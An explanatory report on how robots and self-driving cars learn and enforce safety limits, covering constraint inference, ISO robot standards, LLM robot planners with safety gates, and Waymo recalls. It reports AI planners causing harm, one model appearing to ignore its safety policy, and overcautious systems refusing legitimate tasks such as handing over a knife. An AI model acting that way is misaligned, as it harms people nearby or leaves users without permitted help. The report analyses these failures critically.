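Some methods look for limits by trying out behaviour that might break them, which is dangerous on a real machine. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only recordings of safe behaviour. Its program learns from them how the machine moves, then generates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as probably off-limits. In simulated robot tasks, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that also learned from fixed recordings.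 But the method assumes that the person recorded did the task nearly as well as the limits allow. If they overlooked a faster route, the program may treat that route as forbidden.

### Asking which behaviour is unsafe

Comparisons can fill some of these gaps because people can judge behaviour they would never demonstrate. But an ordinary comparison between two rides doesn't show whether the rejected one was dangerous or merely slow.

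Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024 for language models, asks for the two judgements separately. People compare answers for helpfulness, which trains a reward model, and for harmlessness, which trains a cost model. They also label answers as safe or unsafe. These labels supply something that the Bradley-Terry model lacks, a score at which behaviour becomes unacceptable. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain that a safety label works like a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. If that trajectory has a cost of zero, then

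$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sigma(-\hat{C}(\tau))$$

where $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned cost of trajectory τ and σ is the logistic function.

The PbCRL method addresses a problem with cost models: they can label every trip correctly but underestimate how bad the unsafe ones are. Suppose nine trips in ten are safe, with a cost of −1 each, and the tenth is a bad crash with a true cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which exceeds a budget of zero. If the model gives the crash a cost of only 2, it still labels all ten trips correctly and ranks the crash last, but the average is now −0.7 and the policy appears to meet its budget. PbCRL therefore pushes the cost of unsafe trips further above zero during training.

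Li and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to reach a target, push a box or press a button. Each collision added 1 penalty point. Methods that learned the penalties could each use up to 20,000 answers. The table shows the average penalty per run.

| Task (budget) | True costs known | Standard comparisons | RLSF, an earlier method | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target (20) | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
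| Push a box (35) | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Press a button (40) | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

The standard method exceeded the budget in all three tasks. RLSF stayed well below it but was too cautious to be useful, earning a reward of 5.8 for reaching targets, compared with 23.4 for PbCRL. In two simulated motorway tasks, PbCRL stayed within the budget of 0.1, averaging 0.07 and 0.08.

But no people took part in these robot and driving tests. All the answers came from a program that knew the true costs and made no mistakes. During training, PbCRL also adjusts its push by checking whether the model predicts the right share of unsafe trajectories. The faulty model in the example above passes this check because it correctly predicts that one trip in ten is unsafe. The check covers only how often limits are broken, and the original problem was about how badly they are broken.

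### Adding a reason to each choice

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) worked with real users and a simple car-racing game. They trained a network on 600 recorded drives to imitate the game. A user then drove in this imitation for about five minutes, sometimes unsafely on purpose, and judged 500 pairs of short clips from these drives.

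For each pair, people say whether each clip is safe, and they give a preference only if both are. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward 1.1 points higher than the other clip's, while a label of 1 pushes the gap as wide as training can make it. Safety therefore influences the reward more than speed does.

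Answering took about 66 minutes in total, compared with 62 without the safety questions. The resulting car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on plain comparisons. It scored lower than the better of those cars because it slowed down for bends.

A second person answered the same questions. When both people gave an answer, they disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip, but on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. This suggests that people agree about limits much more than about taste. However, the two could skip unclear pairs, and driving on grass is easier to recognise than most dangers.

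The method tolerates wrong answers about preferences better than wrong answers about safety. The car still rarely left the road when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but it no longer drove safely when they corrupted 15% of the answers about unsafe clips.

The result is still a reward function, so it allows trade-offs. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the researchers slightly reduced the weight on avoiding grass. The car then hit no other cars and very few potholes, but it drove on the grass more often. If both clips in a pair are unsafe, the program records a tie, so the car doesn't learn from that pair that touching the grass briefly is better than driving across it.

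### Finding the limit a crowd shares

Companies often already have many people's comparisons of behavior, but no separate answers about safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract the limits these people share, even though their goals differ and the program isn't told what they are. In one simulated task, some users want the robot to go to one corner of a map and others to a different corner, but all want it to avoid the same hazards.

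Fitting one reward to all the answers captures the shared limit but also the most common goal. If most users preferred the north corner, a robot sent south would still tend to go north. Lin and Brown instead group the answers by the goal they seem to reflect and train a set of skills from them. For a new task, a second policy earns reward only for completing it, but can act only by choosing among these skills, which should all avoid the hazards.

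Averaged over six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method had 2% and 3% of the safety cost of a policy trained only on the task reward. Adding a single learned reward to the task reward reduced that cost to 5%. The method also completed tasks better, earning 92% to 93% as much reward as a policy that knew the true safety rule, compared with 82% for the single learned reward. When one goal supplied ten times as many answers as each of the others, the method's performance barely changed, while the single learned reward did noticeably worse.

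The method needs a lot of data. Each experiment used between 160,000 and 320,000 simulated answers, compared with 500 real ones in Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing game. An engineer who checks only task success can also miss the harm done by wrong answers. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, safety got worse but the robots completed their tasks about as well as before.

Lin and Brown also assume that everyone agrees about what is safe. If passengers accept a close pass that cyclists consider dangerous, as in the earlier example, the answers contain no shared limit.

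### When the limit is wrong

Every learned limit is an estimate, and enforcing it strictly doesn't make it more accurate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how to turn an inferred limit into a control barrier function, which a safety filter can then enforce. If the inference had wrongly picked the empty square C instead of B, where the laptop is, the filter would reliably keep the robot away from C but let it carry coffee over the laptop.

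A robot can handle this uncertainty by keeping a probability for each possible limit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this with recordings, and Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) apply Bayesian inference to people's comparisons of recordings. In the cup example, suppose the robot starts with three equally likely possibilities: only B is off-limits, only C is, or both are. After seeing the detour, it gives them probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so B and C each have a 75% chance of being off-limits.

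How the robot should act depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ruining a laptop is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary detour, the robot should avoid any square with more than a 1% chance of being off-limits, so here it should avoid both. If it were choosing where to put down an empty cup, it could accept a much higher chance of being wrong.

An even more cautious robot could obey every limit that fits the recordings, but it might then be unable to move anywhere new. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes a method that may miss part of what is forbidden, but if its assumptions hold, everything it marks as forbidden is guaranteed to be so. From the detour alone, a method with this guarantee would mark neither B nor C, because each is allowed under one of the explanations.

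Probabilities help only if the true explanation is among those the robot considers. Once the person has carried a full cup through C, the other two explanations no longer fit, and the robot becomes certain that B is off-limits. But if the person was avoiding a loose cable on the floor, a robot arm that could reach over B would avoid it unnecessarily.

People can catch some of these errors, especially if the limit is a short list of squares or objects rather than a large network. Reviewers could start with the cases where the robot's estimates are least certain. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried an automatic check on people's answers. Several reward models, trained on answers known to be correct, predict each new answer, and the program prompts the user to recheck any answer that differs greatly from the predictions. In a preliminary test, the check caught obvious mistakes that the researchers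 had inserted.

The most important test is whether a limit holds in new situations. *ILCL* (2025) transfers learned limits to randomly generated environments and trains new policies under them, which can reveal that a limit only fits the original room. Kazantzidis and colleagues' car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour but drove much worse when both did, probably because it had learned to seek grey and avoid green. In the cup example, engineers should move the laptop, replace it with a tablet and empty the cup, to check that the robot avoids real hazards without avoiding harmless situations.

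### Which learned limits can engineers freeze?

Engineers could reasonably have a machine learn a limit from people and then freeze it, so that later training can't weaken it, if people recognise violations easily, reviewers can understand the limit, and it passes tests in new situations. Keeping drinks away from electronics is a good candidate, because too much caution wastes a few seconds and a mistake damages property that can usually be replaced.

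Limits on braking distance or grip force need independent measurements. Careful people rarely come close enough to these limits to reveal where they are, and most couldn't state them as numbers. Asking people to compare clips doesn't solve this, because serious harm is too rare to appear in most sets.

A learned limit can still make a measured one more cautious. A car could learn from careful drivers to leave extra room in rain, and engineers could fix that larger gap as a limit after testing it. If the same drivers follow too closely in fog, the car should still keep the distance it needs to stop.

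## Which limits must a robot near people obey, and what may its users teach it?

The international standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, already includes many limits on distance and force. Part 1 applies to the companies that make robot arms, and Part 2 to the integrators who install them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition with the 2011 edition. The 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave almost no detail. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added the detail in 2016, and Part 2 of the 2025 edition now includes it.

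One of the four methods keeps an arm that hands tools to a worker still while the worker is near, and another lets it move only as the worker guides it by hand. The other two let the arm move on its own. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before the worker can reach it, while power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard the arm may hit or squeeze.

### How far away must the arm stay?

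The separation distance has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a worker steps towards the arm and the moment the arm stops. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes at 2 m/s², stopping after another 0.5 seconds. The last three values in the table are also made up.

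| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the worker walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.6 s = 0.96 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far it moves while braking | 0.25 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the worker's measured position | 0.08 m |
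| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Separation distance | **1.50 m** |

The worker's own movement makes up almost two-thirds of the total. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s unless the robot measures the worker's actual speed, so a worker who lunges faster than that could still reach a moving arm.

Like the safe distance in responsibility-sensitive safety, this one shrinks as the machine slows down. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed the arm may have at a distance *S*:

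$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S - C')} - aT - v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the worker's speed, *T* is the arm's reaction time, *a* is its braking deceleration, and $C'$ is the sum of the last three terms in the table, 0.19 m. The arm may move at up to 1 m/s when the worker is 1.5 m away, 0.62 m/s at 1 m, and 0.16 m/s at 0.5 m. It must stop at 0.35 m.

Faster reactions and better brakes shorten the separation distance, but the calculated distance is right only if the inputs are. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds, over 50 mm. The distance is then 0.236 m, before adding *C* and the error in the person's position. But an arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 mm, which would raise the distance to 0.436 m.

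Factories often use a simpler version, with a laser scanner that monitors an inner and an outer field around the arm. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows when someone enters the outer field and stops when they enter the inner one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes recording where people usually stand and using that data to redraw the fields. This is a sensible use of data about habits, because the safety distance for each layout still comes from a calculation.

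With better tracking, the arm can work much closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could move next. These methods let the arm keep working about 20 cm from the person, but they require continuous measurements of the person's posture.

### How hard may it press?

A robot arm that must stop 35 cm from a person can't place a wrench in their hand. It can hold the wrench out and wait for the person to take it, or engineers can use power and force limiting for the last 35 cm.

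ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. The limits come from pain thresholds, the points at which increasing pressure starts to hurt. Blunt contact usually hurts before it injures, so the limits leave some margin. Pain thresholds depend on what people report, since only the person feeling the pressure knows when it hurts. But the limits based on those reports are fixed, and a worker can't raise them by telling the robot that a harder knock was fine.

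The limits differ for two kinds of contact. A hand caught between the gripper and a bench can't move away, while a hand knocked in open air can recoil. For a knock, engineers can convert the force limit into a speed limit. If the hand gives way like a spring of stiffness *k*, and all the energy of an arm with effective mass *m* goes into compressing it, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{km}$$

Suppose the force limit is 200 N, the stiffness is 50,000 N/m and the effective mass is 2 kg. The arm may then move at up to 0.63 m/s. Carrying a 2 kg tool lowers this maximum speed to 0.45 m/s. Without the tool, a soft cover that halved the stiffness would raise it to 0.89 m/s.

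Pressure needs a limit separate from force because a corner concentrates the force. A force of 200 N produces a pressure of 20 N/cm² when spread over 10 cm², but 200 N/cm² on a 1 cm² corner. The 2025 edition therefore calls for measures such as rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials. These measures do little to protect a worker who touches the blade of a tool the arm is holding.

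According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition puts the separation formula in a binding annex and the table of force limits in an informative one. However, the binding text refers to the table, requires integrators to measure force and pressure during contact, and requires a separate assessment of contact with the face and head.

### What can the worker teach it?

These rules leave most of the handover open. The robot could deliver the wrench at waist or chest height, from the left or right, quickly or slowly, and before or after the screwdriver. An engineer could have the worker compare only handovers that meet every limit, as in the stop-sign study with passengers.

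When the worker is 1 m away, the arm in the example can learn any approach speed up to 0.62 m/s. If a worker always picks the faster option, the arm will learn to approach at that limit but no faster. Another worker may prefer 0.3 m/s, which the formula also allows.

Workers should not have full freedom to set the handover height and approach path, because these determine which part of the body the robot's arm might hit. A worker who teaches the robot to deliver tools at shoulder height also brings the arm closer to their face. Engineers should therefore measure contact over a range of heights and paths first, then let the worker choose within that range.

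The order of tasks can also create a hazard. In a test scenario from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), someone makes two ordinary requests about a pan that has been on the heat. They ask a robot to move the pan onto a wooden board and then to put the pan in their hands.

There is little evidence about teaching robots over time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports no known benchmark that scores how well real robots fulfil real users' wishes across several sessions. It recommends recording how often the robot asks for clarification, how well it follows stated and learned preferences, and how it handles corrections. It also cites PRISM, a test in which difficulty inferring people's unstated intentions significantly limited every family of models. For now, asking a worker to compare handovers they have just received seems safer than letting the robot guess what they prefer.

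### Hazards that distance and force don't capture

A robot arm that keeps its distance and moves gently can still act unsafely. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water while controlling a real arm, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip.

Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose AI models as planners for robot arms, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, while others were reasonable but had a dangerous shortcut, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In other tasks, something changed partway through, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. The researchers judged each run by hand and counted both actual harm and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

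They then added LEASH, which combines a written safety policy with three checks. The first reviews the instruction, and the second reviews each proposed action. The third, called a commit gate, reviews steps that may be impossible to undo, which are currently opening the gripper and pouring. At each check, a separate model uses the camera images to produce a safety score, and the software blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold.

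| Model | Harmful runs in simulation: alone, with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on a real arm: alone, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 5, 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3, 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10, 5 |

The improvement is large and added less than 2% to the time per run for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But 13 harmless runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Some of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 also came from clumsy movement. Both struck the table, which is a problem that ordinary distance and force limits are meant to address.

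With LEASH, four of the models succeeded on 11 of the 13 real tasks. They never completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. The arm often didn't start, and in some runs it moved the knife far away from the person. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks. An arm should refuse to give a knife to a child, but one that hands tools to a worker has to be able to pass a knife with the handle first.

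Two services built for robots did worse in 39 simulated runs each. The Dream API caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28% of runs, because it was too cautious. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of runs and never succeeded safely. Tests must therefore score both harm and success, because a robot that does nothing would look safe if only harm were counted.

### What models know about physical danger

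Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests a model's judgement without letting it move anything. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0, which has written and video scenarios based on reports from US hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in their mouth from a grandmother's pill case, and the model must name the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action would help.

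Given text descriptions, the leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate on video, GPT-5 by 40% and Claude by 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment for preventing an injury to within half a second in 56% of videos, but half a second can be too long, since a worker in the earlier example could walk 80 cm in that time.

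Another part of the benchmark gives the model a written limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and asks it to point out which objects in a picture the robot may handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included an object that broke the limit. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and checked each one against the limit. The trained model's answers included such objects less often than those of any major model, even when the major models had time to reason.

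Google DeepMind's newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's tasks and calls a VLA to carry out the movements. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows safety instructions and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure.

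These tests are useful for comparing models, but passing them isn't enough to approve a particular robot for a particular kitchen. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic, as a test of the model, neither certifies the whole system nor settles what a given robot may do at a given site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that existing tests of a robot's safety responses don't measure the full time a real robot takes from seeing a danger to stopping. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

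### Is a written rule a constraint?

Developers can't write a formula for every object that shouldn't get wet, so they increasingly give models rules in ordinary language. With the first version of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's researchers produced "robot constitutions", which are lists of such rules. One program generates the rules from real-world data, and another adds exceptions and nuance. The model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none.

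The model receives a rule like this as one more input, next to the camera images and the user's request, and whether it obeys depends on its training. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy altogether. The first section defines a hard constraint as one that has to hold for every action. A rule given only as input doesn't meet that definition, even though it is fixed and anyone can read it, because following it is a learned tendency, even if it is a strong one.

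Checks outside the planner are closer to a constraint. When LEASH rejects an action, the software doesn't run it, however highly the planner scores it. But the check still depends on a learned model to recognise the danger. If the model mistakes a power strip for a ruler, the software will let the robot carry milk over it. Raising the threshold blocks more harmful actions but also more harmless ones.

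This is still far from the reliability of a conventional safety function. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the 2025 edition sets a minimum for each function. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, more than 99.9% of the actions that LEASH's action and commit gates approved were safe. If a robot took ten approved actions per run and one in a thousand was unsafe, it would take an unsafe action about every 100 runs, or roughly every seven hours. The real rate may be much lower, especially in everyday use, where fewer tasks are dangerous. But GPT-6 Astra's 276 simulated runs with LEASH total only about 19 hours, which is far too little to establish a rate near one failure in a million hours.

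Some written rules can become real constraints if engineers find something to measure. A model given a 10 kg limit has to estimate an object's weight from a picture, but a force sensor in the wrist can weigh the object as the arm starts to lift it, and simple software can make the arm put it down if it is too heavy. Engineers could also fit a cup holder with a lid, or lock the knife drawer whenever a child is at home. These measures won't work for every hazard, but they leave fewer for the model to judge.

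The model's judgement is most useful as an extra layer of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about safety before acting and triggers low-level protections, such as collision avoidance, when needed. Those protections should also work without the model. If the arm stops only when the model detects a person, the stop is no more reliable than the model. A laser scanner that cuts the speed by itself still works when the model misses someone.

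The checks also need to be fast. When Zhu and colleagues first used a general-purpose model, each check took about 20 seconds, so they switched to faster models that only give scores. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct safety decision can be useless if it comes too late, and that small errors build up over long tasks.

### Robots in homes, and robots that can fall over

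ISO 10218 does not cover robots that help at home. Part 1 excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots that interact with the public. Part 2 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

Factory limits would be a poor fit for a family. An arm that delivers a cup at the height of an adult's waist might pass a toddler's face. Because the force limits vary by region of the body, a movement that is acceptable near an adult's hip could be dangerous for a child standing in the same place.

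Stopping may not make a humanoid robot safe. A factory arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone nearby. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. This helps protect people who walk up to the robot, but if it trips, it needs enough clear space around it to fall without hitting anyone.

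EU law also treats learned safety functions differently from conventional ones. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers of most other machinery can assess their own products. A neural network that decides when a robot arm must stop could need this outside assessment, though it is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose training has finished. The term clearly does not cover a scanner that uses a fixed formula.

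### When a preference is also a limit

Most of what people would teach a household robot is harmless, such as where the plates go or whether to tidy up before breakfast, but some of it is safety information. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the user mentioned a pear allergy, and in the next round Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate. The Dream API was too cautious after being told about a peanut allergy and would not put down even an empty plate.

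A robot should store an allergy differently from a preference for blue cups. LEASH's action gate receives only the last five actions, so it may miss an allergy the user mentioned in an earlier round. Engineers could instead have the robot add the allergy to a written list, read it back to the user for confirmation and check every food item against it. The robot would still have to recognise a pear to apply a pear allergy, but the allergy would stay on the list in later rounds.

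Users should be able to add limits like this more easily than they can remove them. If someone asks the robot never to carry hot drinks near the baby and it misunderstands, the household may just get its coffee a little later. If someone tells it that the baby will be fine, the robot should still keep the drink away, because the baby has not agreed to the risk.

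## When have trade-offs worn down safety margins on the road?

A safety limit can be weakened unintentionally. In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released new driving software. Over the next few months, some of its cars stopped for school buses, then drove past while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a feature that kept the cars out of other vehicles' way.

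### The school-bus recall

Waymo's engineers had designed the cars not to impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This caused no known problem around stopped buses until the August release changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the failure happened in three steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
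2. The software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped, and the car drove on.

The car gave up the safety of staying stopped to avoid holding anyone up. If the vehicle it was supposedly blocking was the stopped bus, moving achieved nothing, because a bus driver with the stop arm out is not trying to leave.

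Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether engineers wrote this ranking by hand or it came from training, and it doesn't describe the new prediction method. The features for priority vehicles were not new, so an engineer who checked only those features might have found nothing wrong. Each release therefore needs a test of the whole car in front of a stopped bus.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a more alarming incident in Atlanta the same day. A car came out of a side street, stopped beside a bus, steered around its front and drove away along its other side, near children who were getting off. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Austin school district complained that one car drove on while a student who had just crossed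 in front of it was still in the road.

The duty to stop exists because a driver may see a child dashing out from behind a bus too late. A stationary car can't hit the child, but once the car moves, the child's safety depends on its sensors and brakes. Waymo points out that its sensors were fully working and that no collisions occurred. Even so, a car that relies on its sensors instead of stopping has given up that extra protection.

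The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating why the cars were passing buses more often. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of other vehicles' way above staying stopped for a bus.

### What happened after the fix?

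Waymo's cars had received their 20th citation of the school year in Austin by 1 December, two weeks after the company finished the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case on 25 March.

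On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a repair worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA reports that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

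The software fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and much more time has passed since. Suppose the cars passed 12 school buses in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 36 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Outsiders can't work out the real rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)).

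Waymo's reply is also limited evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. The Austin bus in one of these cases had cameras that film passing vehicles, but a car that passes a bus without cameras may never get a ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

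Here the car did stop, but one wrong answer from a remote worker was enough to let it proceed. Waymo could require the car to stay put for as long as its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers. Sometimes a car would then wait behind a bus with a broken arm until a second person checked, which seems a minor drawback.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. A policy trained to imitate the traffic on that street would have learned to pass it too, so ordinary driving is a poor source of training data for this rule.

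### Floods, roadworks and police signals

Waymo issued at least four more recalls in 2026.

| Hazard | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Slowed down for floodwater but did not stop | 1 | As an interim measure, avoid places and weather with a high flood risk |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Drove into the zones at speed | 13 | New software and better information about planned closures |
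| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | 11 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | 1 collision | New software |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, on a road with a 40 mph limit. An empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause, so it is unclear whether a trade-off was involved. The car may have slowed instead of stopping because a stopped car in a fast lane risks being hit from behind. Slowing down is a suitable compromise for a puddle, but it may not help in water deep enough to make the car lose control, so the software needs a depth or a level of uncertainty at which the car always stops.

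The construction-zone recall does involve a trade-off between two safety concerns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars entered the zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the zone, or both. For example, a car might move between two cones to get farther from a slow lorry, but this would take it into the space reserved to protect workers. An instruction to put safety first would not settle whether keeping away from the lorry or staying out of that space matters more.

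Six of the 13 events happened in Phoenix, where cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo doesn't state how many of those seven resulted from the ranking and how many from poor recognition, or whether the ranking was learned.

The repair addressed both. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing down is the most useful change when the car is uncertain, because it gives the car more time to find out whether people are working ahead.

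Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US. It reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

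The cars are therefore no longer allowed to drive in freeway construction zones, which engineers had earlier treated as a trade-off to rebalance. Staying off freeways is a blunt limit, but it doesn't depend on the car recognising a cone.

The recall over police signals followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November. Neither account describes a trade-off, and the fault may have been only in the car's perception. But a car that has stopped for an officer shouldn't treat losing sight of them as permission to go.

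### "Confidently assertive" driving

While these problems were emerging, Waymo was also trying to make its cars less passive. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to run more cars in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

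This trade-off gives up some space and predictability for progress. One regular passenger found that the cars had become much better at driving downtown, but sometimes passed so close to other vehicles that she noticed it from the back seat. A pedestrian described a car that accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. These anecdotes don't show how often the cars drive this way. But the passenger was happy with the change and the pedestrian was not, and the same conflict arises when only passengers compare rides.

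Ludwick describes the change as deliberate, but doesn't explain how much of it came from rules engineers wrote and how much the cars learned. He also declined to discuss particular violations. The school-bus fault appeared in the same months, but Waymo's filing doesn't link it to the push for assertiveness, and a mistaken prediction is enough to explain it.

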